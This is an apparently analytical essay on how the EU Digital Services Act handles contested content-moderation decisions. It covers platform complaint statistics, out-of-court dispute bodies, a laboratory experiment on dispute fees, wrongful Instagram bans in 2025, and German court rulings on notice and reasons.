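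The Commission's findings were preliminary. Bellissens (2025) explains in *European Commission accuses Meta and TikTok of failing to meet their transparency obligations* that Meta could inspect the file, reply in writing and change its systems. If the Commission confirmed its findings, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

In April, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a recommendation that also addresses redress. *Online Safety and Empowerment of Users and Content Creators* (2026) calls on platforms to prevent or mitigate harm to human rights, in particular by providing mechanisms for accountability and redress. Unlike the DSA, it does not bind any platform.

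### 165 million contested decisions

Europeans use these complaints systems heavily. The European Commission reported in *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (February 2026) that platforms had reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years. Users had contested 165 million decisions in all through the platforms' own systems, and about 30% of the challenges succeeded, according to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

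Free internal complaints correct mistakes on a scale that no court or outside body could match. Platforms have little reason to fake reversals, since reversing a decision means admitting a mistake.

However, the 30% is a poor estimate of how often platforms err, because it covers only the decisions that people contested. Some of the complaints may also have come from people whose reports the platform had rejected, so some reversals may have removed content instead of restoring it. The platform also decides every complaint itself. If its rule is unclear or its reviewers share the classifier's blind spots, it will uphold wrongful removals and count them as correct.

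Maynard's figures for the second half of 2025 show how much the rate depends on the platform. Overall, the largest platforms reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed, wholly or in part:

| Platform | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
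| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Google Search handled another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes. Counting them all as failures would lower the overall success rate from 39% to 28%.

A reversal rate above 90% at a shopping site probably means that sellers fix a listing or supply a missing document and the platform then restores the listing, so the rate is weak evidence that the first decisions were wrong. The gap between TikTok and YouTube is harder to explain, because both host short videos from the general public. If YouTube had reversed decisions at TikTok's rate, about 2.6 million more complaints would have succeeded in six months. The two platforms may differ in how many mistakes they make, who complains, or how much persuasion they require before reversing a decision. The reversal rate alone cannot distinguish among these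 explanations.

Using these figures to decide who should carry the burden of proof calls for caution. Under Hay and Spier's formula, if 70% of contested decisions are correct, the platform should carry the burden when presenting evidence costs the user more than 2.3 times what it costs the platform. That threshold would be about 1.2 times on TikTok's figures and 9.4 times on YouTube's.

This reasoning is partly circular. A platform that puts the burden of proof on users will reverse fewer decisions, and its low reversal rate will then seem to show that users are usually wrong and should carry the burden. To avoid this, someone other than the platform would have to review a random sample of the complaints it rejected.

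### What counts as human review

Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not leave the decision to software alone. The initial removal can still be fully automated. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised*, concludes that the Act therefore shifts part of the responsibility to users, who must complain to have a person review their case. The EU's separate regulation on terrorist content is more explicit about human oversight.

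Enarsson writes that people are better than software at recognising irony, intent and cultural references. Platforms have removed posts by drag performers because software misread their phrases. Software also misses codes such as "88", which neo-Nazis use for "Heil Hitler".

Article 20(6) does not specify how much a person must do. "Supervision" could mean that an employee monitors a system that decides thousands of complaints, checking only a few of them. But the requirement applies to the decisions themselves, and the preamble calls for human review wherever platforms use automated means, which suggests that a person should take part in each decision. Husovec reads the Act as requiring at least a proper response to the user's objections, so a form letter repeating the original reason would not be enough.

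Having a person review every complaint would be expensive but not absurd. At one minute each, 165 million complaints would take 2.75 million hours, or about 860 full-time reviewers over two years. That is a modest number across every platform in the EU, but one minute is barely enough to read a complaint, look at the post and check the rule. At five minutes each, the work would take about 4,300 reviewers.

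The Act's reporting rules reveal little about what happens in that minute. Article 15 requires platforms to report each year the number of complaints, the decisions, the median time taken and the number of reversals, and to describe their automated tools and their likely error rates. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they employ for each EU language, including for complaints. Neither article requires platforms to report what share of complaints a person decided, or whether the reviewer saw the automated system's answer first. Meta has publicly committed to human decisions on appeals over disabled accounts, but for a single post in the EU, the café owner has to rely on Article 20(6).

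A reviewer who knows what the machine decided may accept it too readily, a tendency that researchers call automation bias. Even a careful reviewer can slip into it by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose that 70% of contested removals are correct. All of those posts scored above the 0.90 threshold, so the 70% already takes account of the classifier's opinion. A reviewer who sees the score of 0.94 on the screen and treats it as fresh evidence would calculate

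(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.94 / 0.06) ≈ 37,

odds of about 37 to 1, or a 97% chance of a violation. Under a 90% standard with the burden on the platform, the café owner should win at 70% but loses at 97%. A qualified person has decided her complaint, as the Act requires, and the classifier has in effect decided it again.

Reviewers do overrule machines when the mistake is obvious. Reddit's moderators often reversed their bots, but the logs do not record how many wrongful removals a moderator reviewed and left in place. A low reversal rate such as YouTube's is equally hard to interpret, since it could result from deference to the machine, accurate first decisions or many baseless complaints.

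A platform could test whether reviewers defer to the classifier by hiding its decision and score from them in a random half of complaints. If reviewers reversed about as many decisions in both halves, deference would not be the problem. If they reversed 30% without that information and 15% with it, roughly half of the users who should have won were losing because reviewers saw it, provided that the reviewers working without it were as accurate.

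## Out-of-court disputes: the platform loses if it sends no evidence

A platform that wrongly rejects a complaint about its own removal usually loses no money by it, but Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, and the platform has to pay for the proceedings. Platforms lose most of these disputes by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers more than 10,200 decisions made from April 2025 to March 2026. In 72% of them, the Centre ruled for the user because the platform had not sent the disputed content.

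### An experiment with mazes

The legal scholar Martin Husovec proposed a scheme of this kind in 2016. It addresses the imbalance in systems like section 512, which give platforms little reason to resist a removal request. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) cites a Dutch test from 2004, in which a researcher invented a copyright owner and asked ten internet providers to take down an 1871 text by Multatuli, a famous Dutch author. Seven did, although the website stated that the work was in the public domain.

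Under Husovec's scheme, the creator of a removed post pays a fee to complain to an outside body. If she wins, the platform has to restore the post, refund her and pay the body.

Fiala and Husovec tested this on 148 students at Tilburg University in 2018 and 2019. The students played in pairs for money, one as the platform and one as the creator, though the instructions called them only player A and player B. Instead of judging whether a post was unlawful, the platform had to judge whether a maze had a solution. Both players started each round with 10 tokens, and the round went as follows:

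1. The platform has 15 seconds to answer. "Yes" stands for taking the post down and "no" for leaving it up. Half of the mazes have a solution.
2. A "yes" costs the creator 4 tokens, right or wrong, and costs the platform nothing. A wrong "no" adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the platform loses everything it earned in that set of five rounds.
3. The creator, who has 30 seconds to study the maze, can pay 2 tokens to send a counter-notice. The computer carries it out only 25% of the time. When it does, the platform must either change its answer or lose a token.

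These rules reward a platform for removing too much. Five rounds are worth 50 tokens, so a platform loses about 5 tokens on average for a wrong "no". If it has no idea whether the maze has a solution, it can expect to lose 2.5 tokens by answering "no" and nothing by answering "yes". The creator does best by accepting a takedown, which leaves her with 6 tokens. If she sends a counter-notice, she can expect at most 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5 tokens, even if the platform gives way whenever the computer carries one out.

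Everyone played 15 rounds like this. Then 72 students played 15 more under the same rules, and 76 played 15 more with a dispute body added. A creator whose counter-notice had failed could pay 5 tokens to complain to this body, which was a computer that always ruled correctly. If she was right, the platform had to reverse its answer and pay her 8 tokens, which left her with 11. If she was wrong, she finished the round one token in debt.

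The fee discourages weak complaints by making creators, in effect, apply a standard of proof to their own cases before anyone else hears them. Let q be the probability, in the creator's view, that the takedown was wrong. If the platform never gives way, she expects 11q − (1 − q) tokens from fighting and 6 from accepting, so she should fight only when q is above 7/12, or about 58%.

### What the dispute body changed

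Without a dispute body, the platforms learned to remove too much. Their error rate was 28% in the first 15 rounds and 42% in the last 15, when 72% of the errors were wrongful takedowns. The creators learned to give up, sending 65 counter-notices in the first half and 44 in the second. The last 15 rounds compare as follows:

| | No dispute body | Dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were wrongful takedowns | 30% | 19% |
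| First answers that wrongly left content up | 12% | 18% |
| Takedowns that creators contested | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Platform's average profit per round, in tokens | 9.44 | 8.22 |
| Creator's average profit per round, in tokens | 7.24 | 8.19 |

The threat of a dispute changed the kind of mistakes platforms made more than the number. Their first answers were wrong 37% of the time with the threat and 42% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 61% to 74% on easy mazes but did not improve on hard ones, which were probably too difficult to solve in 15 seconds whatever the penalty.

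Most of the gain came from creators using the dispute body. They complained in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and won 58. Platforms also changed some answers after a counter-notice, which brought the error rate to 36% before any ruling. After the rulings it was 25%.

This result depends partly on the dispute body never making mistakes. If it had got one ruling in five wrong at random, it would have corrected a net 40 errors instead of 58. The result is also less favourable when the same students are compared before and after they got the dispute body. In their first 15 rounds, without the body, 70% of final outcomes were correct, and afterwards 75% were, a difference that is not statistically significant. Fiala and Husovec explain that platforms make more mistakes as they gain experience under the old rules, so the early rounds are a high benchmark.

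The players' total profits hardly changed, because creators gained roughly what platforms lost. But no player in the game represented the people harmed by unlawful content, and platforms with a dispute body left up more content that should have come down.

The experiment also did not require either player to produce evidence, the step that has since caused the most trouble. The computer had the answer to every maze, so a platform could not prevent a review by staying silent.

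### From the laboratory to the law

The European Commission adopted Husovec's fee structure in its 2020 proposal for the Digital Services Act. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that the final law differs in two ways. Dispute bodies' decisions are not binding, because experts and policymakers feared that binding decisions would privatise the courts. Users also pay a nominal fee or none at all.

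EU users can challenge a platform's decision about their content, their account or their reports about other users, according to *Recommendations on out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) by CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies. Users can choose any certified body that covers their dispute and do not have to use the platform's internal complaints system first. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases.

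The platform pays the body's fees. If the user wins, the platform must also refund any fee she paid and her other reasonable expenses. If she loses, she owes the platform nothing unless she manifestly acted in bad faith. Both sides must engage with the body in good faith, and either can still go to court.

Article 21 has no rule for a platform that sends nothing, so dispute bodies deal with silence under their own procedures.

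Competition has since made all eleven certified bodies free for users, while the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan and colleagues point out that a body that charges users is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, the Italian body dropped its €10 fee, and Hungary's regulator cut its body's fee from about €10 to zero in March 2026.

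Sullivan and colleagues, who work with a platform association, the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, argue that a fee structure meant to improve quality now encourages quantity. In the experiment, a creator needed to be fairly confident of winning before she complained, whereas today a user can complain even if she thinks she has a 5% chance.

Some evidence supports their concern. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found that 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received were inadmissible. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. But when the Centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, so users were often right to complain.

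Charging only the losing side would bring back the experiment's incentive for platforms. But if users paid nothing, a dispute body with no other income would earn money only by ruling for users, a problem that a computer does not have. Charging platforms in every case removes that incentive to favor users, but the platform then saves no fee by being right once the dispute has begun.

### Most decisions are defaults

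Appeals Centre Europe reviews disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. A grant from the Oversight Board's trust helped establish it, according to Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, so Meta indirectly helped fund a body that rules on disputes about its own platforms.

The user fills in a short form, and the Centre asks the platform for the content. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour. Otherwise, the Centre's staff decide whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. The average case takes 65 days.

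The Centre reviewed the content in only 2,907 cases. It overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them and upheld it in 1,193. The other 7,378 decisions were defaults. The share varies with the type of dispute:

| What the user challenged | Decisions | Decided by default | Platform overturned after a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of an account | About 5,200 | About 97% | 35% |
| Removal of the user's own content | Nearly 1,800 | About two-thirds | 52% |
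| Refusal to remove reported content | Over 3,200 | About one-third | 63% |

The default rate is lowest where the user can supply the evidence. A reported post that stayed up is still online, so the Centre can view it through the user's link even if the platform sends nothing. It cannot do that for a removed post. Someone who has lost an account may not know which post caused the suspension.

For suspensions, the Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, or send something of little use, such as the user's profile text. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes. The Centre does not accept disputes about child sexual abuse material, so these figures leave out many of the most serious accusations.

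A platform may have a financial reason for staying silent. Suppose it costs e to find and send the file, the file would win the case with probability q, and losing costs the platform L more than winning. It is worth sending the file only if

q × L > e.

In the experiment, the platform's cost of losing (L) was 8 tokens or more. In practice, L may be close to zero, because the platform pays the fee whether it wins or loses and can ignore a ruling against it. If finding the file costs €5 and the platform would win 65% of the time by sending it, sending it is worthwhile only if losing would cost the platform more than about €7.70.

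Cost may not be the only reason platforms send no evidence. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reported that YouTube sent the Centre no content in the Centre's first reporting period, when it could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about the platform. A YouTube spokesperson replied that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, according to *Social media platforms not cooperating on EU content disputes*. YouTube began to send content after the two later signed a data-sharing agreement, which suggests that the legal obstacle was at least partly real.

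### What silence proves

A default decision penalises the platform for not producing evidence, but does not show that the original decision was wrong. Appeals Centre Europe ruled for users in 59% of cases where it saw the content, and in 88% of cases when defaults are included. The 88% is therefore a poor measure of how often platforms were wrong.

As in Hay and Spier's videotape lawsuit, silence counts against a party only if that party would have produced favourable evidence if it had any. Platforms were silent in about 97% of suspension disputes. Suppose half of those suspensions were wrong. Even if platforms were silent in every wrongful case, they would still have been silent in 94% of the justified ones. Silence would then be at most 1.06 times as likely after a wrongful suspension as after a justified one, so it would be almost no evidence that a suspension was wrong.

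The inference could be stronger for removed posts. Platforms were silent in about two-thirds of those disputes, so under the same assumption, silence could be up to three times as likely after a wrongful removal as after a correct one, though the figures do not show whether it was.

The few suspensions that the Centre reviewed are a poor guide to those it decided by default, because platforms chose which files to send. The Centre overturned about a third of the suspensions it reviewed, but platforms may have sent the cases they expected to win, or those in which a single serious post was easy to find. In one case, TikTok sent a post that praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment, and the Centre upheld the suspension. The true overturn rate could be anywhere from about 1%, if all the suspensions decided by default were justified, to about 98%, if none were.

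Reviewing only the last post can also miss mistakes in earlier strikes. A platform may suspend an account after five strikes, each for a different post. If the last post broke the rules but two of the earlier strikes were mistakes, the suspension was still wrong.

These uncertainties weigh against making default decisions binding. Even if the reviewed suspensions are representative, restoring all 5,000 or so accounts would bring back about 1,750 that the platforms had wrongly suspended and 3,250 that had broken the rules. This would be better than restoring none only if a wrongful suspension were nearly twice as bad as the return of a rule-breaker. That seems plausible for someone who lost ten years of photographs and contacts over a rude joke, but not if many of the restored accounts belong to scammers.

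Binding defaults would also affect people who are not parties to the dispute. In about 1,100 cases, the user who won by default had asked the platform to remove someone else's post. The Centre ruled against the platform without reading the post. If such rulings were binding, the person who wrote the post could lose it because the platform sent no evidence.

A user who wins by default may gain little. Suppose the café owner skips the internal complaint and goes straight to the Centre. If the platform doesn't send her screenshot, the Centre can rule for her after 30 days. But nobody outside the platform will have considered whether "Charming" was sarcastic, and the platform can leave the post down. Appeals Centre Europe says it hears every week from frustrated users in this position.

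### Whether platforms carry out the decisions

A user's win matters more if the platform acts on it. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures for User Rights in 2025. Some of the authors work for User Rights and the others for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice, so both groups have an interest in the system's growth.

User Rights has the same difficulty getting evidence. In cases about restricted content where it expected the platform to send the material, it decided 66% on the basis that information was missing, nearly always in the user's favour. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded proceedings and in 72.1% of those that involved a substantive legal review.

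User Rights measures effectiveness in two ways. The first is how often the platform ends up treating the content as the body recommended, including cases where the body agreed with the platform. This was about 65% overall, almost 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. The second is how often users got what they wanted, which was 69% for TikTok, 53% for LinkedIn and under 7% for Meta's platforms.

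The same law applies to TikTok and Meta, so the law alone can't explain the gap. The platforms may differ in the kinds of dispute they attract, how easily their staff can find an old decision, or how willing they are to follow an outsider's advice. Whatever the reason, a user's chance of a remedy depends heavily on which platform removed the post.

Many disputes end before any ruling. User Rights first forwards the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its own decision. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases, but the rate was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. At the Central European Appeals Hub, a Slovak body, platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 16 of 165 cases. These early reversals are the closest real-world parallel to the experiment, where a complaint could persuade the platform to look again. Some may correct real mistakes,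 but in other cases the platform may have decided that one post was not worth a dispute.

Appeals Centre Europe knows less about what platforms do with its decisions. It made more than 1,000 decisions in disputes brought by three civil society groups over hateful content, and found against the platform in 68% of those it reviewed. It knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. But some do have an effect. A Czech photographer who blurred the nipples in a nude picture, as Meta's rules require, brought a dispute in December 2025 and got the picture back the following March.

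Article 21 in practice differs from the experiment on all six questions:

| Question | Experiment | Article 21 in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act first? | The creator, once a counter-notice has failed | The user, who can skip the internal complaint |
| Who must produce evidence? | Nobody | The user identifies the decision, and the platform has to send the content |
| How sure must the decider be? | The computer is always certain | Article 21 sets no standard |
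| What happens on silence? | If the creator is silent, the platform's answer stands | If the user is silent, the decision stands; if the platform is silent, it often loses, but it can ignore the ruling |
| Who reviews? | A computer that makes no mistakes | Outside experts, if they receive the content |
| Who pays? | Mainly the loser | The platform, win or lose |

### The dispute over what platforms must send

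In June 2026 the dispute bodies' ODS Network published a position paper, dated 12 May, that asks regulators to settle who must show what. It wants platforms to send the following in every case:

- the post exactly as the user saw it, including any caption
- a reference number and the time of the decision
- the rule that the platform applied

When a dispute concerns a comment, the bodies also want the thread and the original post. Hartmann and colleagues' tests showed that software can mistake replies that challenge hate for hate, and a human reviewer who sees only the comment could make the same mistake.

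For suspensions based on several strikes, the bodies want this material for every post that led to a strike. They also ask platforms to keep the records of a permanent suspension for at least 360 days, so that the platform still has them to send.

Platforms are unsure whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, allows them to send so much. This concern is weak when users ask for a review of their own posts, but stronger when a thread contains comments by people uninvolved in the dispute. The café owner's screenshot may show the name of the person who threatened her. The ODS Network replies that the duty to cooperate in good faith provides a legal basis for sharing what a reviewer needs. It promises to ask for as little personal data as possible and to explain why any extra material is necessary.

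Europe's data protection authorities have accepted a similar argument about a different duty. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) state that the Act's rules on protecting minors can be a legal basis for processing personal data, but the platform must show that the processing is necessary and proportionate. If the same reasoning applied to Article 21, a platform could lawfully send the disputed post but might have to justify sending the whole thread.

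When a platform refuses a dispute because it acted on a user's behaviour, the dispute bodies accept this reason for phishing, malware, logins from blocked devices and similar conduct. They do not accept it for repeated rule-breaking posts or for impersonation through a false name and picture. One template reply in the position paper cites "account integrity and authenticity" without identifying the post, the rule or the evidence.

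The dispute bodies want platforms to prove, with evidence specific to the case, that only signals unrelated to content led to the penalty. The risk of helping spammers avoid those signals could justify withholding technical details from the user, but it hardly explains a reply that does not name the rule.

The bodies take the same approach when a platform says the user is outside the EU. Users declare where they live, and platforms often answer with a template about "account-level country signals". The ODS Network says the platform should then have to produce evidence against the user's declaration. If a platform says another body is already handling the same dispute, the network expressly puts the burden of proof on the platform, since only the platform can see the cases at every body.

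*Expired restrictions.* Some platforms claim that a dispute no longer exists once a restriction has ended. In the network's example, a user posted about a candidate on 25 November, before an election on 1 December. The platform removed the post on 26 November, restored it on 3 December, and then refused to take part in a dispute because the restriction was over. By that logic, the café owner would have no case if the platform restored her warning on the Monday after the market. The network argues that the decision itself gives the user a right to a review, and that otherwise platforms would have an incentive to use short restrictions that nobody could challenge.

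MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025) reports that Google, Meta and TikTok are among the platforms that have warned about rising costs and abuse. They endorsed a paper by the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership that also criticised unclear fees and unpredictable rules on sharing information. The ODS Network replies that each dispute body sets its fees with the regulator that certified it, and that the figures so far don't suggest a worrying level of abuse. It insists that platforms also pay for default decisions.

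Platforms and dispute bodies also disagree about fees when a platform corrects itself. Some platforms have restored an account after a dispute body contacted them, then refused to pay, arguing that there was no longer a dispute. Charging nothing would be unfair because the body has already done some work, but a full fee would give the platform less reason to look again early. The ODS Network accepts that bodies may charge an adapted fee. A clear discount for early correction would bring the system closer to Husovec's original idea, because the platform would save money by finding its own mistake.

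The network's most ambitious proposal is a presumption that platforms will carry out well-reasoned decisions. A platform could refuse only for a compelling reason specific to the dispute, such as a clear error or a conflict with another law, and not because it disagreed with the result. Rulings would remain non-binding, but the platform would have to justify any refusal.

The strongest objection is that lawmakers deliberately made the decisions non-binding, and a presumption with such narrow exceptions comes close to undoing that choice. The duty to give reasons is easier to defend, because without it nobody can tell whether a platform considered a decision or ignored it.

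Even if regulators accepted the presumption, it might not help most people who win. It covers well-reasoned decisions by legal or policy experts, and a default decision contains no reasoning about the post. Appeals Centre Europe's figures suggest that nearly three-quarters of decisions could fall outside it. Platforms would then have another reason to send no evidence, because a reasoned ruling against them would be harder to refuse than a default. The presumption would work better alongside a penalty for not sending evidence, such as a higher fee for default decisions.

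### Guidance since June 2026

The European Commission held a workshop on Article 21 with the largest platforms and national regulators on 20 October 2026. On 13 November it published the *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which it had commissioned from outside experts. They conclude that the system is working and developing but needs clearer law, more consistent procedures and good-faith cooperation between platforms and dispute bodies.

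The study examines five problems that largely match those in the ODS Network's paper: which decisions users can challenge, what information the two sides exchange, how platforms tell users about dispute bodies, fees, and whether platforms carry out decisions. It recommends measures for each but does not represent the Commission's view on whether any platform complies with Article 21. The Commission says it will use the results in its continuing supervision of the largest platforms.

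The European Commission has also accepted commitments from Meta to make it easier to report illegal content and use internal complaints on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). An easier complaints process could spare some users an outside dispute, but it would not help the Appeals Centre with the thousands of suspension cases in which Meta has not sent it the content.

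## Account bans, hidden evidence and the courts

Dispute bodies can do little for people who lose an account. Platforms hardly ever send these bodies the evidence behind a suspension, and Appeals Centre Europe does not hear disputes over child sexual abuse material. Someone banned for child sexual exploitation therefore depends mostly on the platform's own appeal and, if that fails, on a court. In 2025 many Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta had accused them of this without saying which post, photo or message it objected to.

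### The bans of 2025

In early June, Instagram users around the world reported bans without warning or apparent reason, according to TechCentral.ie's *Instagram users complain of massive bans*. Many got no answer to their appeals. An American television report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, describes one ban notice. On 2 July, Instagram told Natalia, a nurse in a children's intensive care unit, that it had disabled her account for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity. The notice did not identify any post or message.

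BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 people contacted the BBC and over 36,000 signed a petition accusing Meta of false bans. That article and BBC News' *Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules* (2025) both describe several cases in detail. Lucia and Ryan are pseudonyms for two of the people in this reporting.

| User | Rule Meta cited | What Meta did |
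|---|---|---|
| David, Aberdeen | Child sexual exploitation | Suspended him on 4 June, disabled his accounts permanently after he appealed the same day, and restored them shortly after the BBC raised his case |
| Lucia, Austin | Child sexual exploitation | Suspended her for just over two weeks, and restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case |
| Ryan, London | Child sexual exploitation | Banned him in May, restored his account at the end of July, and banned him again hours after the BBC asked about him |
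| Yassmine Boussihmed, Eindhoven | Account integrity | Banned her in April, restored her accounts in August after questions from the BBC, and suspended her personal account again five minutes later |
| Duncan Edmonstone, Cheshire | Cybersecurity | Banned him for 12 days in late June, then reinstated him |

David lost more than ten years of messages and photos. Boussihmed's dress shop lost clients, and Edmonstone, who has stage four lung cancer, lost touch with the patient groups he calls his lifeline. Ryan, a former teacher, feared that the police would come to his door.

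Meta acknowledged in June that it had banned some Facebook groups by mistake, but it denied that there was a wider problem and did not comment on individual cases. In July it announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. It changed its policy on child sexual exploitation three times in the weeks after 17 July, without saying whether the changes were related to the disputed bans.

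The reversals show that Meta made some grave mistakes but not how many. Reporters chose the cases, people with strong claims have more reason to approach a reporter, and Meta may have restored some accounts to avoid bad publicity. In Ryan's case, the BBC understands that a human moderator checked his ban in June and upheld it. Weeks later Instagram apologised by email and told him that he had done nothing wrong. At least one of those conclusions was mistaken, so human review did not by itself settle the case.

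Meta automatically removed over four million suspicious accounts worldwide in a year, according to ANI's *Meta Removes Child Abuse Ads After Government Notice* (2026). Even if 99% of those removals were correct, about 40,000 would be wrongful, enough to explain the tens of thousands of complaints.

Similar reports continued in 2026. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users could often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* describes a user whose case Meta's AI closed without letting her appeal. Meta's promise that humans will decide appeals over disabled accounts does not help users who cannot appeal. In October, Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Meta was still banning individuals and organisations without clear reasons. The bans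 often hit queer and progressive accounts, and critics accuse the company of censorship.

### Answering an accusation without particulars

Lucia could only guess what Meta had accused her of. She had posted a photo of herself and a 21-year-old friend in bikini tops, and wondered whether software had mistaken them for children. She had also sent videos to her younger sister. If Meta had told her which of these was the problem, she could have proved her friend's age or explained that the girl was her sister. Without that information, she could not tell whether either answer was relevant, since Meta might have been objecting to something else.

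The California veterans in *Speiser* also had to prove a negative, but they knew what they had to deny. A banned Instagram user has to show that nothing in years of posts, comments and messages broke a broad policy. The reviewer sees the suspicious item without knowing its context, which the user could explain if they knew which item it was.

A general denial doesn't help a reviewer decide an appeal, because guilty and innocent users can equally well write "I did nothing wrong". Suppose a platform bans 1,000 people, 900 of them rightly. After reading a general denial, the reviewer should still think the ban 90% likely to be right. Now suppose the platform tells each user which item led to the ban. Perhaps 60 of the innocent users can then supply something checkable, such as a friend's date of birth, and only two of the guilty ones manage to fake it. A reviewer who restores those 62 accounts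 is right 97% of the time.

Naming the item would be worth doing even if returning one abuser to the platform were 20 times as bad as banning one innocent person. Returning two abusers would then do as much harm as 40 wrongful bans, and the reviewer would have corrected 60. If ten abusers could fake the evidence, however, naming the item would do more harm than good. The case for telling users more therefore depends on how hard it is to fake an answer.

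If leaving a violator's account up is 20 times as harmful as banning an innocent user, the threshold formula also supports a ban whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Few people would object to suspending an account on slight evidence while somebody checks whether a child is in danger. But such a low standard makes the user's evidence more important, because an innocent user whom the reviewer considers 90% likely to be guilty can't get that figure below 5% without it.

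### The case for secrecy

Some evidence should stay secret. A platform that attached an illegal image to its notice would be distributing the image again, to someone it suspects of wanting it. Even a description can hurt a victim. If a 14-year-old reports a private message, a notice that identifies the message also reveals to the sender who reported it.

Platforms also worry that explaining a ban could help offenders evade detection. If software recognises known abuse images by comparing uploads with a database, an offender who learns which of 50 uploads caused the ban also learns that the other 49 may not be in the database. But an offender can learn the same thing without an explanation by opening a new account for each file and seeing which accounts are banned.

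American law also requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. A detailed notice could alert a suspect before investigators act. But Instagram's notices already tell users that the ban is for child sexual exploitation, which is enough warning for a guilty person to start deleting files.

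These reasons for secrecy are strongest for private messages and illegal images. They hardly apply to a photo of two adults that the user posted publicly, or to a comment under someone else's post. Secrecy may be justified in some exploitation cases but not all. When users sue, courts share the job of deciding which cases justify it.

### German courts: notice, reasons and a reply

A platform's terms of service are a contract with its users. The law treats the two sides as equals who agreed on it, but *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* points out that users of a large platform mostly have to accept its rules as written. German law partly corrects for this by letting courts strike out standard terms that treat one side unfairly.

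On 29 July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, did this to Facebook in two cases, III ZR 179/20 and III ZR 192/20. The company had deleted users' posts and suspended their accounts over alleged hate speech, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Germany’s federal court declares Facebook’s hate speech curbs to be in breach* (2021). As Etteldorf (2021), in *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective*, explains, the terms were invalid because Facebook had not undertaken to:

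- tell users about a deleted post, at least afterwards
- tell them in advance that it intended to block their account
- give the reason
- let them respond and get a new decision

According to a survey by Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2022), the German parliament's research service, a Berlin appeals court held in 2019 that a platform may not remove a permissible statement of opinion. In its later rulings, the Federal Court of Justice instead accepted in principle that platforms can set their own rules, provided that users receive this information and can reply. The court limited how Facebook could enforce its rules more than what the rules could forbid.

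Lower courts have applied the rulings in users' favour. In OLG München (2022), the higher regional court in Munich held that a user can in principle stop a platform from deleting a post or blocking the account again if its terms lack these guarantees. It also held that users who relied on the invalid terms were not acting in bad faith. Under this approach, a user can win without showing that the post complied with the platform's rules. As with a dispute body's default decision, the platform loses because it left out a step. The argument works only until the platform rewrites its terms.

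German civil courts generally require each side to set out, and if necessary prove, the facts its own claim or defence depends on. On that principle, a banned user would have to show that they had a contract and that the platform blocked their account, and the platform would have to show the breach that entitled it to do so. The duty to set out the facts would matter most in a child exploitation case, because a platform that said only that the user broke its child safety rules would give the judge no facts to assess.

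The 2021 cases concerned posts that everyone could read, which made it easier to say what the users should be told. The advance notice they required also suits insults better than suspected child abuse. Warning a suspected abuser before blocking the account would leave children exposed and give the suspect time to delete evidence. The platform could instead suspend the account at once and hear the user's side straight afterwards, but the user would still need to know the reason.

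### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, offers another route. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes on its own and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

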